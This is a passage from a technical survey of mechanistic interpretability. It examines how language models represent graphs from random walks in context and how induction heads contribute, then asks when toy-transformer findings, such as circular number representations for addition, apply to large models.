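Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. With explicit coordinates, both Gemini models scored near the maximum. These were leading models in 2025, and the results may not apply to their successors.

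### Copying and the grid

A model can predict a valid next word in a walk on a graph without representing the whole graph. Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so an induction head can find a valid answer by copying one of those words. Park and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing Llama's accuracy with that of a model that copies perfectly once it has encountered a word once or twice. The accuracy curves did not match, but this rules out only perfect copying, because a real copying circuit may need more repetitions.

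*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested the role of copying by ablating attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The intact model gave valid neighbours on the 4-by-4 grid a total probability of about 0.90. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 0.40, and removing the 32 heads that attend most to the previous token reduced it to about 0.30. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

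The grid was still visible in the activations after the induction heads were removed, so an intact grid is not enough for accurate predictions. Removing the previous-token heads disrupted the grid. Arditi suggests that these heads create it by accident. They add information about the previous word to the current one, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's activation, averaged over many occurrences, contains a mixture of its neighbours.

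The four-word ring shows how effective this mixing can be. Suppose the words start as vectors of length 1 at right angles, so that all the squared distances are 2. Adding to each word the average of its two neighbours reduces the squared distance between neighbours to 1 and leaves the distance between opposite words unchanged. The words then form a square, and the energy share drops from 0.67 to 0.50. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors and the links of the grid, and one round of mixing was enough for PCA to show the grid.

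The previous-token heads are active from the start, so this account does not explain why the grid appears only after many words. Real heads also transform what they move, whereas the calculation adds it unchanged.

The directions that display the graph affect the output, which rules out the strict by-product reading, in which they have no influence. Park and colleagues changed the first three principal components of the last word's activation to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 77 percent of the time on the ring and 68 percent on the grid, compared with 20 and 17 percent without the change.

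However, the same directions also identify the word, because each word on the four-word ring has its own position on the square. Moving "apple" to the position of "milk" may therefore make an induction head copy whatever followed "milk" earlier. The intervention can't distinguish this copying from looking up neighbours on a map.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama both infers the graph behind a prompt and copies from earlier text. They alternated stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk that used the same 16 words. When each graph supplied half the text, PCA showed the two graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. Running Arditi's mixing calculation on the same text would test that claim. Copying can also be more selective than they assume. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure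 in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that match longer runs of preceding words, which might be enough to distinguish grid stretches from ring stretches.

One of their measurements also conflicts with their interpretation. In a ring walk, the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, whereas a better fit should have lowered it.

Their interventions are more informative. They patched the final activation from a walk on one graph into a walk on the other that ended at the same word. In late layers, this transferred the preference for the first graph almost completely, even for links that had never occurred in the receiving prompt. But those links could have occurred in the prompt that supplied the activation. Because activations near the last layer largely determine the next word, the patch may only have transferred a prediction copied from that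 prompt. Steering with the average difference between the two graphs achieved 45 percent of the full change in preference, while random vectors had almost no effect. Llama therefore seems to have a general signal for which graph the text follows, though this signal may not be a map.

### Why the models fail to apply it

Copying would account for much of what Lepori and colleagues found. When formatting tokens separate the walk from the answer, the current token is no longer a word on the graph. An induction head would attend to what followed that formatting token earlier, so the model first has to retrieve the last word of the walk. Copying also cannot produce the answer to "two rows down", because a word and the one two rows below it are never next to each other in the walk.

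A second possibility is that the layout forms too late in the network. Lepori and colleagues chose the length of each prompt according to how well the last and third-to-last layers fitted the graph. Information that first appears in a late layer at one position can reach later positions only in the layers above it, which would leave few layers for working out the rule and applying it. The researchers suggest making the layout available to earlier layers but did not try it.

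The later steps might also use layout information from directions that neither measure captures. Lepori and colleagues describe the representations as largely "inert", but did not intervene on them during either task. Their results show that the models could not apply the structure reliably, but not whether the models did not use the representation or used it badly.

The prompt itself might also disrupt the representation. The layout was at least as clear when the walk was in the user's message as when it was in the reply, which rules out part of this explanation. Walks of 1,500 tokens did not help, nor did worked demonstrations of the whole task. But the disruption could come after the walk, because the same words fitted the graph less well in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk. This is expected if previous-token heads create the layout, since words in the examples generally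 do not follow one of their neighbours in the graph.

### Other contexts and other architectures

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found that the kind of text also matters. They measured how sharply the path of Gemma-2-27B's activations turned from one token to the next. On grid walks, the path became straighter in the middle layers as the context grew, and the model's scores for valid neighbours rose as the path straightened. In tasks made up of questions with example answers, straightening was inconsistent and did not track the model's success. The researchers conclude that models learn from prompts in several ways. Lepori and colleagues' rule task combines both kinds of text, so the model may not rely on the representation it develops during the walk when it processes the examples.

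Hosseini and colleagues also argue that the model isn't only copying, because adding the test walk to the context once beforehand hardly changed the predictions. But their test excluded only runs of four or more words from the rest of the context, and an induction head needs just a pair.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares ordinary "dense" models with looped models, which apply the same block of layers more than once, and with models that gain depth during training by duplicating layers. The largest dense models have three billion parameters. The researchers include graph tracing on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 grids, but they measure only the probability of valid neighbours and draw no conclusion from this task about which architecture is better.

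In their other experiments, removing many induction heads impaired the largest looped and grown models more than the dense one, both at learning from examples and at predicting later tokens. If those models also traced graphs better, stronger copying could be the reason. They trained each architecture only once at each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### What small models could settle

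Training small transformers from scratch could show whether copying is enough to produce the grid. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a model with two attention layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Researchers could train such a model on random walks, with the words in new positions for every sequence. If the model learned only an induction head and its activations still formed the grid, the grid would not be evidence of anything beyond copying. Researchers could then track the energy word by word to find out why the grid appears late.

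Researchers could use a slightly deeper model to test whether the failure to apply the layout comes from the training data. They would train one version on walks alone and another on walks followed by questions about rules such as "two rows down". If both versions represented new grids equally well but only the second could answer such questions about them, the training data would be the likely cause. To check whether the second version uses the layout, researchers could swap two words' positions in its activations and see whether its answers change as the rule requires.

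Hosseini and colleagues' hardest version of the grid task would help to distinguish copying word pairs from using a map of the grid. Each place on the grid has four interchangeable words, and certain pairs of words from neighbouring places never occur together in the walk. A model that only copied pairs it had seen could not predict the missing ones. A small model that did predict them would have to combine what it had learned from other words at the same two places, and researchers could trace how it did so.

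## What a toy result supports about a large model

A toy transformer that adds numbers on circles could support any of three conclusions about a large language model. The weakest is that the mechanism is possible. A single working model proves this, even one with hand-written weights. A stronger conclusion is that the mechanism is a hypothesis worth testing in the large model. This requires evidence that ordinary training finds the mechanism, on data that have something in common with natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues claim about this much for their account of truth. The strongest conclusion is that the mechanism operates in a particular large model, and it rests on four premises:

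1. The two models share the parts of the architecture and the training objective on which the mechanism depends.
2. The feature of the data that produced the structure in the toy model is also present in natural text.
3. The large model contains the same structure.
4. The same intervention on that structure has the same effect in both models.

### Objections and replies

Toy and large models seem to meet the premise about architecture, since both use attention and feed-forward layers to predict tokens, but models with the same architecture can differ a lot in what they can do. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the behaviour of real transformers with seven mathematical theories that classify tasks as easy or hard for them. They trained four-layer transformers on 19 such tasks, with up to 65,536 examples each. They also described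 17 of the tasks in words to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5, with three solved examples per prompt and reasoning switched off.

The small and large models got different grades on six of the 17 shared tasks. The small models solved five that the large ones did not, including deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros. The sixth task was to tell whether a graph contained a given link, which the large models could do but the small ones learned only with extra training signals.

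The theories also fitted the small models better than the large ones. The most accurate theory, C-RASP, treats attention as a plain average over earlier positions. It correctly predicted the results on 16 of 19 tasks for the small models and 12 of 17 for the large ones. The large models failed 15 of their 17 tasks, so predicting failure on every task would have been more accurate for them than C-RASP.

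These are differences in task scores, though, and a model can fail a task while containing the relevant mechanism. One task was the kind of copying that an induction head does. The large models failed it on long inputs, although nearly all of them probably contain such heads. They had only three examples to learn from. When GPT-5 could write out its reasoning, it solved most of the tasks.

The premise therefore has to specify which parts of the architecture matter, and the theories' mistakes help to identify them. Theories that let each attention head select only one position wrongly predict that transformers cannot learn to compare ones with zeros. Because attention in C-RASP does not depend on content, C-RASP wrongly predicts that transformers cannot learn the copying task. A simplified toy model can mislead in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues' model, for example, developed a truth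 direction from entirely true data.

Sceptics object to the premise about data because the researcher designed the toy data to contain the regularity that the model learns. That regularity may be weak in natural text, and a large model may learn it differently or not at all. A simple task may also favour a tidy solution that a model trained on many other tasks would never reach.

Defenders can reply that controlled variation is the only direct way to learn which property of the data is responsible for what a model learns. Many properties occur together in a fixed corpus, and analysing the finished model cannot separate their effects. When Bietti and colleagues varied the trigger characters between sequences and changed nothing else, the copying head began to respond to any repeated character. This identifies a cause in the toy model. Researchers have to measure natural text, or alter it and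 train again, to find out whether the same cause is strong enough there to have this effect.

Even when a large model has the same structure as the toy model, the structure may have a different cause. Pythia's truth direction, for example, does not seem to come from normalisation. A match is better evidence of a shared cause when the toy model predicts details that other explanations do not.

Interventions have a similar weakness. Steering Llama3-8B worked but did not show how the model computes truth. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that neurons and attention heads in large models tend to respond to several unrelated things, so removing one can change the output for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The best remedy is to intervene on an intermediate step where rival mechanisms would produce different results. Researchers did something close to this in the line-break studies when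 they drew attention away from the last line break.

### Numbers in large language models

Numbers are a good test of the argument because researchers understand the toy models unusually well and have looked for similar structures in several large ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear function of nine values: $a$ itself, and

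$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

A circle combined with a line makes a helix, and the whole arrangement is also called a helix. The periods suit decimal numbers. For example, all numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with period 10.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they patched in activations calculated from the formula. For example, in the prompt 47 + 30, the activation at 47 could be replaced with the one the formula gives for 12. If the model uses the helix, 42 should then become more likely. At the best layer, these patches raised the logit of the new answer by an average of 7.21. Copying the real activation raised it by 8.34, and copying only its first nine principal components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations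 harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

The evidence does not show whether the models use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is where the algorithms differ, and a helix for the sum is compatible with both. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. Ordinary sums, unlike modular ones, do not wrap around. The numbers 15 and 115 are at the same point on all four circles, so the model needs something else to separate them. The helix's linear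 component could do this, but the toy models of modular addition do not need one.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic using many heuristics carried out by particular neurons. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, and its activity is also a wave with period 10.

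Neither account explains why training on text produces circles. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this in models with about 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each number from 0 to 999 was a single token. Like Nanda and colleagues, they looked for waves in the number embeddings. They found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of model they tested. The same waves appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the text.

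Number embeddings can contain a strong wave with period 10 without separating numbers by their last digit. Suppose an embedding is a single value, the number's last digit plus its count of tens. The average value rises with the last digit, which produces a strong wave with period 10. But 19, 28 and 37 all have the value 10, and the best possible guess at the last digit from the value alone is right for only 109 of the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999, barely better than chance. Fu and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that waves are necessary for a linear probe to work but not sufficient. They found a real example in an LSTM, an older type of network without attention. Its wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it as a transformer's residual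 stream does, largely fixed this.

Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including work by Nanda and colleagues, for inferring too much from waves. The criticism is weaker against Nanda and colleagues' main result, because they also removed the waves and measured how much worse the model performed.

Fu and colleagues changed the text in one way at a time and retrained the transformer to find out which property of the text matters. The table gives the probe's score for the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

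| Training text | Score |
|---|---:|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | About 0 |

The waves survived every change, even randomly redrawing the numbers, which preserved only how common each one was. The probe's success depended on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. A sequence with only one number cannot contain a sum, so arithmetic is not the only source of the structure.

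Arithmetic can be a source too, and its link to the toy models is closer. In a long sum, the model writes the answer in tokens of three digits each. Where the two numbers have the tokens 700 and 600, the answer has 300, with 1 carried to the next token, so each output token is a sum modulo 1,000. Transformers trained only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits developed embeddings from which probes recovered the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, almost perfectly. When all the numbers and answers fitted into single tokens, no sum had to be reduced modulo 1,000, and the probes stayed near chance. When the sums were written in base 15, the probes instead recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

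The premise about data thus holds for long sums, where the model has to solve the same kind of problem as the toy. For ordinary text, Fu and colleagues found a different cause. Training on text also went differently, with the waves and the probe's accuracy both growing smoothly, without grokking. Their probes show what can be decoded from the embeddings, not what the model uses. However, the model trained on original text learned long addition faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers.

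The premise about structure holds in that toy models and language models both represent numbers on circles, but it fails for the frequencies of those circles. In the toy models, the frequencies depend mostly on random starting weights, while language models mostly use periods that suit decimal notation. Interventions show that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama use circular representations of numbers for addition, but nobody has shown by intervention that they combine two numbers as the toy models do. The evidence therefore supports the strongest conclusion for the representation. For the Clock algorithm, it supports only the middle conclusion, that the algorithm is a hypothesis worth testing.

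### What separately trained models share

A mechanism could also be an accident of one training run. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for what separately trained models have in common. He searches for a small set of directions along which the activations vary and on which the output depends. He calls these directions an algorithmic core if keeping only them preserves performance and removing them reduces it to near chance.

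Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences in which each of four tokens depends only on the one before it. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each model had a three-dimensional core. The cores were nearly at right angles to one another in the models' activation spaces, yet a linear map could align them almost perfectly.

He also fitted a matrix that predicts each core's next position from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues matched those of the rule that generated the data, which he takes as a sign that the cores encode the rule. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four points that do not lie in one plane span three dimensions. If a core simply gave each token its own point, the fitted matrix would therefore have the same eigenvalues wherever those points were.

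Three transformers that added modulo 53 all developed rotations when they grokked, but each used different frequencies. With continued weight decay, their cores then grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions needed to do the task hardly changed, but researchers would have had to remove many more to make the models fail.

Weight decay spreads the calculation over more frequencies because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the frequencies are equally useful and their strengths must add up to 1, the penalty for a single frequency is $1^2=1$, while the total penalty for ten frequencies with a strength of 0.1 each is $10\times0.1^2=0.1$. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact. Even on a simple task, a solution does not always stay compact, and the number of circles in a toy model partly depends on when its training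 stopped, so it would be a mistake to expect the same number in a large model.

Schiffman next examined six pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in the late layers controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. Reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 51 to 1 percent and raised that of "are" from 6 to 75 percent. Reversing it while the models wrote longer texts also produced errors with "has" and "have", which Schiffman had not used to find the direction. These errors suggest that the direction does not just represent a preference for certain verbs, as one so near the output might.

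The missing-name task needed cores at two places, the repeated name and the final token, which together had 16 to 143 dimensions. After Schiffman aligned the models' activations, a linear map fitted in one model to predict the second core from the first also worked in the others. When he swapped the first core, the transferred map predicted an average of 60 percent of the change in the second, compared with 77 percent for a map fitted in the same model.

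These results suggest that large models often arrive at similar solutions, which makes it more reasonable to generalise from one large model to another. They do not show that toy models arrive at the same solutions, because Schiffman did not compare toy and pretrained models on the same task. The missing-name results suggest that the solutions can differ, since the large models pass information between two depths, while Adhikari's toy model needs only one layer.

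Whether two models share a mechanism also depends on what counts as the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways components of different models may correspond. They may do the same job, occupy similar layers, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or have a similar geometry in the weights or activations. A toy result may carry over to a large model in some of these respects but not others.

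Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the first step of an induction head. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size, though slightly earlier in larger ones. Their layer varied much more, even between runs of the same model size, as it did in Musat and colleagues' toy models. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his data do not show that they do the same job in every model.

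Trott argues that such comparisons will still matter once automated tools can analyse each new model directly, because researchers would need a theory of which of the resulting circuits are alike and why. He considers induction heads among the most promising candidates for a mechanism that generalises. They do the same job in models of many sizes, develop at similar times and in similar relative positions, and always work with a previous-token head. They also meet the four premises better than circular addition does. Natural text contains the kind of unfamiliar pairs that lead toy transformers to form induction heads, and Llama-3.1-8B relied on these heads to continue walks on a grid.
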